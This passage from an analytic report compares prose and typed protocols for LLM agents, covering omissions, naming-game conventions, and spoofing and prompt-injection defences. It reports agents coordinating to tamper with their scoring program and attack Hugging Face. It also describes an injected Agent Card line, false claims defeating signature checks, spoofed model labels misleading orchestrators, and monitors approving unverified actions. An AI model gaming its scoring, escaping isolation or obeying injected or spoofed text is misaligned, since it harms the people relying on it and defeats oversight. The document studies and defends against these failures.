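### Facts that never reach the other agent

A message's content can also be wrong because it omits something. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, studied omissions with a task that resembles the chair order. One agent knows what a customer ordered, another knows the product's specifications, and a third model has to decide whether the product matches the order. The order and the product each have a connector type, capacity and temperature rating.

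In one version, each agent reported only its estimate of the probability of a match. Suppose there are two equally common types of connector. An agent that knows only which type the customer ordered will correctly report a 50% chance of a match, and so will an agent that knows only which type the product has. Both reports are valid and accurate, but the agents can't use them to determine whether the connectors match, as they could if each had reported the type it knew.

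Chu and Shen measure what such a format loses. If *Y* is whether the product matches, *P* is the set of probability reports and *U* is everything the agents know, then, leaving aside information that all of them share, the loss is

Δ = *H*(*Y* | *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*)

Here *H* is the remaining uncertainty about *Y*. For the connectors, the reports leave one bit of uncertainty and the underlying facts leave none, so Δ is one bit, which is all the information there was to learn about *Y*. In the full task, the best way of combining the probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the facts gave it in all 60. A factory and a carrier could lose information in the same way if a schema required each to send its chance of meeting the 1 March deadline, when the sales agent needs the date the chairs will be ready and the date of the next lorry.

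In other versions, the agents chose which facts to send and a program copied the values into the messages, so no agent could misstate a fact. In the main experiments, the two Qwen models each produced 4,992 messages, all in the correct format. But when the agents took turns within a limit of 64 tokens, the smaller model got 10 of 60 cases wrong and the larger one 7, and in every wrong case a necessary fact was missing from the messages. Given all the facts, the same models answered every case correctly.

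The order's temperature requirement was missing from 46 of the smaller model's 60 conversations and 40 of the larger model's. The instructions explain much of this. They gave the first speaker 21 tokens and advised it to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fit in 19 tokens. When each agent had 32 tokens and could send four facts, both models got all 60 cases right. So a protocol's designer can cause an omission that looks like the agent's mistake.

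In a second task, one agent had to ask for an entry in another agent's table of error codes. Google's small Gemma-4-E4B left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, and in 31 of these it sent an empty message, which the format allowed. It answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the question and the right entry got through. The smaller Qwen model left out the question much less often, but in 17 of the 18 errors that followed these omissions, it gave its answer with complete certainty.

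A stricter schema would have caught many of these omissions. If the question had been a required field, software would have rejected all 31 empty messages, and a required temperature field would have exposed the missing requirement before anyone made a decision. This is an advantage of typed fields over prose, though Chu and Shen didn't test it. It works only for facts the designer knew to ask for. For example, a chair buyer whose warehouse has a low doorway needs to tell the seller, but a standard purchase order is unlikely to have a field for that.

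### When agents have the facts but not the answer

Even complete information doesn't guarantee a correct result. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, the larger Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed notation and had to read one entry from it. It was right in 22 of 25 cases. When it could reason for up to eight times as long about the same messages, it was right in all 25.

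This is harder for groups. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data among 2 to 100 agents and asked them for a joint answer, such as the largest number anyone held or a sorted list of all the numbers. The agents decided what to say. Depending on the run, they messaged one another individually, sent every message to the whole group, or left notes in shared files. The average success rates were 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

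To check that the tasks themselves weren't too hard, Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent. On the hardest tasks, with the amount of data meant for ten agents, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 60% of the time alone and 9% of the time as a team. The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When they were looking for the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is the most efficient arrangement. They then went wrong in three main ways, which often occurred together:

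| What went wrong | Share of reviewed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answered too early | 37.2% | It had heard from 28 of 100 agents |
| The agents gave different answers | 29.9% | 100 agents produced 12 answers |
| An agent had all the data but miscalculated | 28.6% | It answered 619, and the total was 620 |

A formal protocol might prevent the first of these errors. In BSPL, the designer could mark every agent's partial result as "in" for the final answer, so that an agent with only 28 of 100 results couldn't validly send that answer. The rule that a field has only one value per key would make conflicting answers invalid, though the agents would still need a way to choose the right one. Both rules constrain the order and consistency of messages, which a schema for individual messages doesn't do. Neither would help an agent that miscalculates. Liu and colleagues compared channels,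 not formats, so their study doesn't show whether such rules would raise the success rate.

In the chair example, a rule like this could stop the sales agent from replying until both factories had reported their stock. The agent would still have to realise that 400 and 100 make 500, and that the buyer would accept delivery on two lorries. Lee's agents had a similar difficulty with the part of the task that the format didn't cover, and agreed on a format far more often than on a purchase.

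### Does meaning drift from one agent to the next?

Zhou and colleagues argued that each restatement in ordinary language adds a small error, so meaning drifts as a message passes from agent to agent. None of these experiments measured this drift. The agents in GenCoord worked in pairs, so no message passed through a long chain of agents. In Chu and Shen's tasks, a program copied the facts. Liu and colleagues scored the final answers and didn't track how a message's wording changed along the way.

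CypherMAS comes closest, because on the ring each coded text takes 12 handovers to reach its decoder, and the answer takes another 12 to return. A single wrong character could spoil the result. With free text, every agent running on GLM-5.2 got the right answer back, as did 99% of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With typed messages on the chain, nine of the eleven models altered no texts, though the smallest model altered 27. Strong models can therefore copy a string exactly many times, even when they write the surrounding sentences themselves.

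However, a coded string is unusually easy to pass on intact, because it has no meaning that an agent could paraphrase and the instructions tell the agent to copy it. The evidence suggests that "500" and "2027-03-01" would survive a long chain in prose, at least with a strong model, but we can infer little from it about vague wording such as "by the start of March". In Xu and Wu's experiment, a small model did worse with instructions that another model had rewritten, which hints that even one restatement can lose something.

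A proper test would send the same order down a chain of agents, once in prose and once with typed fields, and check how far its meaning had drifted by the last agent. Until someone runs this test, we can only say that drift is plausible for vague wording and unlikely for exact values. Agents can reduce drift without a formal protocol by forwarding the buyer's original sentence with their own summary.

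### How much depends on the model

Formatting errors largely disappear as models improve. Qwen-7B broke CrewAI's schema in most of its attempts at school mathematics, while five of the ten models never broke it. The weak models that seem to need a fixed format most therefore have the most trouble using one. Software can reject their malformed messages, which is better than misreading them, but the instruction still doesn't get through, and the smallest models may be unable to correct the message. A company that runs a small model can train it to use the format, as Zhu and colleagues did with a model with fewer than a billion parameters, or let ordinary code fill in the fields.

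With strong models, typed messages didn't raise the success rate in any of these experiments. GLM-5.2 did about equally well with both formats in CypherMAS, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on the ring with free text (99% against 69%). A fixed format can still be useful because software can require the facts a designer knows to be necessary, a short notation can save time, and typed messages make it easier to trace a failure to its source. Errors in what messages say and how agents use them depend more on which facts the protocol requires, how well the model judges those facts, and how long it is allowed to reason than on the format.

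These results may understate how much a fixed format helps when agents belong to different companies. In CypherMAS, Silo-Bench and Chu and Shen's tasks, all the agents in a run used the same model. Two copies of one model will probably interpret "by 1 March" in the same way, even if the phrase is ambiguous, while models from two different developers may not. A simple first step would be to rerun CypherMAS with a different model at each position, replacing its coded messages with ones that two models could interpret differently.

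## Can agents form stable conventions by themselves?

If two companies' agents interpret "by 1 March" differently, their developers can define the phrase in a protocol. The agents might also settle on one interpretation by dealing with each other repeatedly, as people do with a nickname. Researchers test this with the naming game, in which randomly paired players earn a reward for choosing the same name. Groups of LLM agents usually agree on one name. But nearly all of these groups consisted of copies of a single model, and agreeing on a name is much easier than agreeing on who must report a late delivery.

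### How the naming game works

*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) presents the simplest version. A group of agents has to name one object, and each agent keeps a list of the names it knows for it, which starts empty. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are picked at random.

1. The speaker says a name drawn at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
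2. If the hearer's list contains that name, both agents delete all their other names.
3. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the name to its list.

Suppose two agents in a larger group need a name for a type of chair. After some earlier meetings, the first agent knows only "stacker" and the second only "nester":

| Meeting | What the speaker says | Result | First agent's list | Second agent's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
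| Start | | | stacker | nester |
| 1 | First agent: "stacker" | No match | stacker | nester, stacker |
| 2 | Second agent: "nester" | No match | stacker, nester | nester, stacker |
| 3 | First agent: "nester" | Match | nester | nester |

The two agents could just as easily have agreed on "stacker", because the first agent picked at random in meeting 3. Their agreement is fragile, since either agent may next meet a third one that says "stacker" and put that name back on its list. Even so, simulated groups in which any agent can meet any other always end up with one name. The number of meetings this takes grows roughly as *N*^1.5 for a group of *N* agents, so doubling the group requires about 2.8 times as many meetings in total and 1.4 times as many per agent.

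People playing a similar game can also reach agreement. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited participants online and showed each pair a picture of a face, which both had to name at the same time. A match earned each player 50 cents, and a mismatch cost each 25 cents. Players saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how many others were taking part. In groups of 24 where any two players could be paired, everyone was using the same name by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 and one group of 96 also agreed. But when each player could be paired only with the same four neighbours, no group agreed. Clusters of neighbours settled on different names, and the most popular name reached only about a third of the players.

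### LLM agents play the game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) gave the game to groups of agents running on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most groups had 24 agents choosing from ten letters. The prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", and the agent had to choose Player 1's letter. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt also listed the agent's last five rounds, with both players' choices and the score, but didn't mention a group or a change of partner.

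Groups converged on a single letter whichever of the four models they ran on. Groups using three of the models converged by about population round 15, and those using Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. A population round has as many two-agent meetings as there are agents, so each agent had taken part in about 30 meetings by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

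A furniture maker with thousands of orders a year would get through thirty meetings quickly, but a conference company that orders chairs once a year would need thirty years. The agents in the game also learn immediately whether they have matched, whereas a buyer may not discover that the seller misread "01/03" until the chairs fail to arrive. The agents learn largely by failing, since two new agents choosing among ten letters with no preferences match only one time in ten.

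Agents don't always reach agreement, even in the naming game. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had small models decide how a hearer should respond to a proposed word. Groups of 150 agents running on a Llama or a Mistral model settled on one word. Groups running on Microsoft's phi3, at the setting that made its answers least random, still hadn't agreed after 175,000 meetings, and each agent's list held about 30 words. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible. The models had to answer "Do we add w to the list?", but a "yes" made both agents delete every word except w, while a "no" made the hearer add w.

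### A preference that no single agent has

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though all were equally good. Sometimes this was because agents favored a letter from the start, as nearly all did with "A" when it was in the pool. But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have when tested alone.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced one case with Llama 3.1 and just two letters, Q and M. An agent with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. Now suppose two such agents play each other repeatedly. The first happens to start with Q and the second with M, and after that mismatch each copies the other, so they mismatch again:

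| Round | First agent remembers (own letter, partner's letter) | Chance it picks M | Second agent remembers | Chance it picks M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 51% | Nothing | 51% |
| 2 | Q, M | 95% | M, Q | 0.5% |
| 3 | Q, M then M, Q | 55% | M, Q then Q, M | 85% |

By round 3 the two agents' memories are mirror images, so an impartial model would choose M with one memory as often as it chose Q with the other. Llama 3.1 instead chooses M with probability 0.55 in one case and 0.85 in the other. If the agents choose independently, they match on M 47% of the time (0.55 × 0.85) and on Q 7% of the time (0.45 × 0.15). They are almost seven times as likely to match on M as on Q, though neither preferred M at the start, so a company that tested its agent alone would not see this bias.

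The same preferences affect how firmly a group keeps a convention. Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one, and looked for the critical mass, the smallest share of these agents that made the whole group switch. It ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67% with Llama 2 (16 in 24), though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds and the Llama 2 agents five. The threshold also depends on which letter the group starts with. Llama 3.1 groups that began with the weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

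A convention can be much harder to replace with one alternative than with another. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass, the share of holdouts needed to move a group from one word to another, for every pair of eight words in both directions. With one DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents were enough to move a group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Holdouts could sometimes avoid a high threshold by first moving the group to a third word, though fewer than one in ten of these indirect routes took fewer holdouts in total than the direct route.

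### Could the models have remembered the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups in the 2025 experiment created their own conventions. They point out that the simulation's code trims an agent's list of names after a match, which makes another match on the same name more likely. They worry more about data leakage, meaning that the models may have been trained on descriptions of such games and may just be reproducing the published results.

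To check, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. They asked each model these questions ten times. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the letters wouldn't help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the payoffs. An entirely new game might help, but someone would have to invent one from which we could also learn something about real behaviour.

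In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend the trimming as a standard part of the naming game, but they don't show that the agents would agree without it. Later simulations by the same research group do show this, because each agent forgets only its oldest round and the agents still agree in nearly every case.

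Their answer on data leakage is stronger. When they asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, every model said one opponent. A model that followed the textbook advice for two players would keep repeating its first successful letter, so different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would stay divided. The groups also gave up established letters when enough holdouts appeared, which wouldn't be expected if the models were only reproducing agreement from their training data. The three concede that it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model learned in training.

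I think each side is right about a different claim. Barrie and Törnberg show that the experiment can't test whether models would discover the value of coordinating, since the prompt states that matching is rewarded and the models have already learned how to respond. The reply shows that recognising the game doesn't determine which letter a group adopts or how many holdouts it takes to overturn that choice. The reversals are weaker evidence of anything sophisticated, because agents could produce them simply by copying their partners after a mismatch, and Llama 3.1 agents switched letters after 97% of first-round failures. It matters little to a company deploying agents whether that habit came from training text about coordination games.

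Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran several social games on twelve open-weight models. In the naming game, the agents at first seemed to agree without negotiation because they all saw the ten names in the same order and shared a preference among them. When each agent had its own order, groups running on seven of eight models still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth model became unreliable. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters for every choice, so this explanation doesn't account for their result.

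Bin Tareaf also found that one model stopped forming conventions when the agent's persona was described in a table instead of a sentence. This matters because two companies will rarely format their agents' instructions identically.

### Why a small trial can mislead

A group of 24 agents may settle on one word while a group of 10,000 running on the same model settles on another. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by simulating agents instead of calling a model for every move. With two words to choose from, each round has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five rounds can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers made a table, known as a policy, of how likely a model was to choose each word given each memory. A simulated agent looks up its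 memory in the table and draws a word at random with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with live models.

Researchers built policies for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, using pairs of words that often reveal social bias. Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the group grew. A few chance early matches can decide which word becomes the convention in a small group, but their effect averages out in a large one, where the agents always settle on the word the model tends to favour. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

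A few groups never agreed. Large Llama groups got stuck between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more". Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though individual agents of all four models had almost the same initial preferences.

### Where the holdouts sit

In most of these simulations any agent could meet any other, but real agents differ widely in how many others they deal with. A large marketplace's agent might deal with thousands, and the conference company's agent with three or four. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulates between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks of different shapes. It replays the policies already extracted from the four models instead of querying the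 models live.

Agreement took up to twelve times as long in sparse networks. The network also changed which word won in two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. But sparse connections could also help groups agree. Llama groups never settled on "old" or "young" when any two agents could meet, but they did when each agent kept the same four neighbours.

The shape of the network had its largest effect on stability. On the most uneven network, about half of the agents had only four or five connections, while 2.5% had 36 or more. With 10,000 agents, the median critical mass was about 3% if the holdouts took the best-connected positions, 16% if chance placed them, and 35% if they took the least connected ones. On a more even network, position made less difference:

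| Position of the holdouts | Most uneven network | Holdouts among 10,000 agents | More even network | Holdouts among 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 2.6% | 260 | 6.4% | 640 |
| Random | 16.0% | 1,600 | 12.8% | 1,280 |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 3,490 | 15.4% | 1,540 |

There are about as many holdouts (260) as agents with 36 or more connections. A few busy marketplaces could therefore change a convention that thousands of small buyers follow, and so could one owner who used false identities to get enough well-connected positions.

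These medians combine widely varying results from four models, eleven word pairs and both directions of change. In 15 of the conditions tested, the convention collapsed with no holdouts, while in 27 it took at least 95% of the agents to overturn it. Sparse connections don't always make a convention easier to overturn. With Phi-4, the critical mass for displacing the favoured word fell from 29% when everyone could meet to 13% when each agent had four neighbours, but with Llama it rose from 24% to 31%.

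Neighbouring agents on a network can also agree with each other while the group stays divided. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran groups of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours. By the end, pairs matched between 85% and nearly 100% of the time on average, but many groups still used several letters, much as Centola and Baronchelli's participants did when they had only four neighbours. A longer memory made this division worse. On the less clustered networks, agents that remembered two rounds matched 99.6% of the time, while those that remembered ten matched 85%, probably because they kept acting on old mismatches that no longer mattered. Giving agents more memory to help them coordinate might therefore have the opposite effect.

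### Agents built on different models

Every group described so far ran on a single model, so these results don't show that agents running on different models would agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found some evidence that they might. They showed 240 histories from their Gemini runs to two other companies' models and asked which letter each would choose next. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. All three apparently follow much the same rule, which is roughly to pick what recent partners have picked.

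But the models answered separately in this comparison rather than playing a game with each other. Small differences can also build up, as they did in the groups that chose between "her" and "his". We can't tell from runs with one model whether GPT-4o agents and Qwen agents that traded with each other would settle on either word, divide into two camps or keep switching.

Experiments suggest that agents coordinate better without communicating when they come from the same model family. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), groups drawn from a single family, such as several versions of Llama, coordinated better in each of the tasks compared. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used a stag hunt, a game in which an agent gains most by joining a group hunt but does badly if the others stay away. Agents from four different model families never cooperated when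 they couldn't send messages, while agents in a same-family setting cooperated 52.2% of the time without them. Cooperation among the four families rose sharply when agents could send one-word messages, and they quickly adopted the word "stag" as their signal.

Agents from different companies may be able to coordinate largely through simple explicit signals, where agents from one model family can rely on shared habits. Agora's demonstration fits this, since its agents ran on three companies' models and agreed on formats by proposing and accepting them in writing. In the chair order, an agent that writes "1 March 2027, arrival at the warehouse" doesn't have to wait for a convention about dates to form.

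### Descriptions that settle but don't get shorter

A letter has no meaning that two models could interpret differently. Reference games, in which one player describes a picture and the other picks it out from a set, are closer to ordinary language. Over many rounds, human pairs usually develop short private names for the pictures.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents and mixed pairs. Each pair described ten abstract figures five times, with the players taking turns as describer and guesser.

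| | Two people | Two GPT-5 agents | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, first time through | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct guesses, last time through | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description, first time through | 20 | 58 | Between the other two |
| Words per description, last time through | 6 | 56 | About 30 |

The GPT-5 agents formed a kind of convention. They reused each other's wording more than people did, and their accuracy rose from barely half to almost perfect. But they hardly shortened their messages, since nothing in the game penalized them for long descriptions. People mostly used comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed triangles and their positions. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons, its descriptions became as brief as people's, and two GPT-5 agents still understood each other well. Training can have a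 similar effect. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models trained both to succeed and to keep messages short developed conventions that human listeners could follow. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that training on human conversations also helped.

The results from mixed pairs are more worrying for heterogeneous agents. People and GPT-5 each formed conventions with their own kind but did much worse together, and telling GPT-5 to write like a person didn't close the gap. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret what they see in similar ways, not just write in a similar style. Models from two different companies probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person, so they may do better than these mixed pairs. Pairing GPT-5 with another company's model would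 test this directly.

Researchers disagree about how much the agents learn from each other. Jones and colleagues argue that a pair that starts at 56% and ends at 99% must have built its terms during the game. But they also cite a 2026 study in which pairs of AI agents formed no conventions and became less accurate, perhaps because one agent gave all the descriptions. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) attributes the length and make-up of agents' shared phrases to the models' usual way of writing, not to negotiation between partners. If that is the main cause, copies of one model would have an advantage that two different models might lack.

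### Moltbook, Emergence World and a shared channel

Agents outside such experiments have developed more elaborate forms of cooperation. According to Passaro and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, have organised into communities with a steep hierarchy of contacts. They also mention Emergence World, a continuously running environment where groups of dozens of agents created and maintained shared institutions. An institution is closer to a norm than a letter is, because it usually gives its members duties.

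It is harder to tell where such rules come from. The person who runs an agent can tell it which community to join or which rule to defend, and the designers of an environment can suggest institutions in the instructions they give every agent. Thousands of agents could then follow the same rule without having developed it themselves. To show that agents developed a rule, a researcher would need to see their instructions and find that agents with no instruction about the rule adopted it after watching others follow it. To show that agents also enforce the rule, the researcher would need further evidence, such as cases where agents censured or excluded a rule-breaker without any human telling them to, and the rule-breaker then changed its behaviour.

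The clearest case of unrequested coordination occurred in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects to tamper with the program that scored their work. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues describe what may be the same incident. Agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel, developed conventions for communicating within hours, and within days converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks. Agents can evidently coordinate on much more than a word when they have a common aim. But these agents had one developer, and the case doesn't show that they would enforce a duty that some of them would rather avoid.

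### From a word to an obligation

A procedure is harder to agree on than a word because the agents must do different things in the right order. For example, the seller's agent could read back each delivery date and the buyer's agent could confirm or correct it. Both sides benefit from this, so once established, the procedure could last as a naming convention does. But the agents would have to find the whole sequence, and the game's feedback, which is only match or mismatch, wouldn't show which step had gone wrong.

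An obligation adds a conflict of interest, as with the late chairs, where each side gains by hiding its own bad news. Bin Tareaf's experiments include a standard game with this structure, the prisoner's dilemma (the seller's payoff first):

| | Buyer is candid | Buyer hides bad news |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller is candid** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seller hides bad news** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, candour lasts only if the agents expect to meet again, care about their reputation or face a penalty.

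The models that formed naming conventions behaved much less dependably here. Over ten rounds of this game, no model's cooperation rate fell within the range found in human studies. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. In another game, four agents could contribute points to a common pool. Each point given left the giver 0.6 points worse off but raised the group's total by 0.6. Eight of eleven models began with contributions close to people's, but none ended close to them. Bin Tareaf rates only the formation of naming conventions as a robust finding and the study's other findings as exploratory.

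A buyer that needs early warning of a late delivery therefore shouldn't wait for agents to develop a norm of candour. It can write a duty to warn into the order, tie it to a public trigger such as the Friday stock report, and attach a consequence, such as the right to cancel if a report is missing or shows a shortfall.

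## Which approach better resists spoofing and prompt injection?

Suppose that in February the furniture maker's agent receives a message asking it to deliver the 500 chairs to a different warehouse. A thief may have sent it in the conference company's name, which is spoofing. The company's own agent may have sent it but given the wrong address. Or the message may include text meant to make the seller's model do something else, such as disclose another customer's prices, which is prompt injection. Each problem needs its own defence:

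| The seller needs to know | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Who sent this? | A login or digital signature that software checks |
| Is it true? | An independent source, such as a phone call to the company |
| Will the model obey text that it should only read? | Nothing in the message itself; it depends on the model and on what its tools allow |

Formal protocols are much better at establishing who sent a message, because software can check a signature but not the sentence "I am the buyer's agent". They have a smaller advantage in establishing whether a message is true and in resisting prompt injection, since most of them carry free text that a model has to read.

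### Why a model may obey text it should only read

An ordinary program keeps instructions and data apart. The seller's order software accepts only a number in the quantity field, so it rejects a sentence entered there instead of following it. An LLM receives everything as one sequence of tokens, including its owner's instructions, the order and any text from other agents. Developers can mark where the outside text begins and ends and train the model to give its owner's instructions priority. But the model still has to work out from the words which parts to act on, and it can get this wrong.

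With A2A, prompt injection can happen before the two agents exchange a message. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues explain that a buyer's agent puts the wording of a seller's Agent Card into its model's context, the text the model works from. One of the 310 public cards they collected, for an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies, mixed ordinary marketing with a line telling other agents to make this one their top recommendation. The line contained no obvious command, so a filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would have missed it.

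Typed fields leave less room for injected instructions. A message that holds only CHAIR-220, 500 and 2027-03-01 can't carry an instruction. But delivery notes, product descriptions and reasons for a delay are usually free text, and putting that text inside JSON doesn't make it safer for a model to read. A protocol's resistance to injection therefore depends on how much free text reaches the model.

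### What a signature proves

The sender's software signs a message by combining its text with the sender's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. A2A makes signing Agent Cards optional, but if the furniture maker signs its card, a buyer with the right public key can detect an impostor's card or an altered one. The buyer still can't tell whether the maker has stacking chairs, or whether the card's text is safe for a model to read.

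An agent can treat a valid signature as evidence that a false claim is true. In *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026), an agent chose between two software packages in a catalogue. In each of 72 pairs, one publisher had added a false sentence about its rival's package, for example that its developers had stopped work on it. The publisher used its own account and the sentence contained no instruction, so this was neither spoofing nor prompt injection. The agent chose the dishonest publisher's package all 72 times. When the entry carried a valid signature, the agent still chose it 69 times, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Across thirteen more agents, the false sentence succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, though some agents never fell for it and others almost always did.

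*PCM* (2026) argues that a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie", and proposes that agents hold no keys. Their tool calls would instead pass through a separate service that they can't control, which would sign the results. A payments agent asked to refund $120 could then check the facts behind the request without trusting the agent that sent it. In the chair order, such a service could prove that the seller's stock system returned "500", but not that the count was correct.

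### Agents that accept a claimed name or authority

An agent that doesn't check identity may trust whatever name it sees. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied orchestrators, agents that divide a job among other agents called subagents. Each of the 1,890 tasks had four subagents, three that worked for the user and one with a risky goal. The researchers could change the label showing a subagent's model or model family without changing the model itself. They ran eight orchestrator models in up to three software environments each, producing 27,826 valid runs.

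Reversing the family labels, so that outsiders appeared to belong to the orchestrator's family, nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response. Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four subagents didn't solve the problem. A safer response was then available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrators still followed the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average (range 48% to 100%).

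The 72.0% includes runs in which the labels were true or hidden, so false labels alone can't explain it. Another model scored the runs, and its agreement with human experts was good but not perfect. The reversed-label result is clearer evidence of spoofing. It also counts against a simple case for structured messages, since a label in a structured field is no more reliable than a sentence if nobody verifies it.

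Models can also accept an unverified identity on the basis of tests they devise themselves. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them, and all five replied that they couldn't verify this. The researchers then asked each model to devise a test. Claude refused, and ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that the answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, though the researchers had prepared the answers without any inside information. This acceptance didn't give the researchers secrets, extra permissions or anything else they tried to obtain. This was a small demonstration with a human user, but an agent could improvise a similarly worthless test when it meets an unknown company's agent.

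Agents sometimes act on requests without asking for any proof. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model tested ran a harmful command when another agent requested it. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Their eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and agents that were vulnerable to false identities. The case studies show that these failures happen in realistic conditions, but they don't measure how often.

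### How "unverified" turns into "authorized"

A claim can gain authority on its way through a chain of honest agents. In Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, a model acting as a safety monitor had to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to a company's data. An accompanying note stated that the action was authorized. In one version the note marked this claim as unverified, and in the other the mark and the claim's source were missing. Four of the eleven monitors responded as follows:

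| Monitor | Approved when marked unverified | Approved without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% |

These monitors at least paid attention to the mark. Some others, such as Mistral-7B, approved every action either way.

Agents lose the mark that a claim is unverified even without an attacker. When models shortened notes to store them in memory, they dropped the mark from 36% to 90% of the notes, depending on the model. In a full chain with a summarizer, a memory and a monitor, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the mark reached them intact.

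This is a more specific version of the drift that Zhou and colleagues predicted for prose, and it has been measured. Hu recommends attaching the claim's status to it as structured data, which should preserve the status because software could copy it unchanged from one agent to the next. But a monitor may still ignore it. When Hu used a better summarizer, the wording about verification survived in 98% of cases, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, while others stayed vulnerable or began refusing legitimate requests. A "verified" field would therefore protect the buyer reliably only if software blocks the action whenever the field is false.

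Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of block in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* An agent received a claim, for example that a manager had approved a $100 expense, and an invalid proof of approval. It could request the payment, seek confirmation or do nothing. A separate program checked the proof before paying.

| Model | Requested the action despite an invalid proof | Program carried it out |
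|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected, because the researchers wrote the program to reject invalid proofs. They are still useful because they don't depend on the model. A company can't choose which model its trading partner uses, but it can require such a check before money leaves its own bank account.

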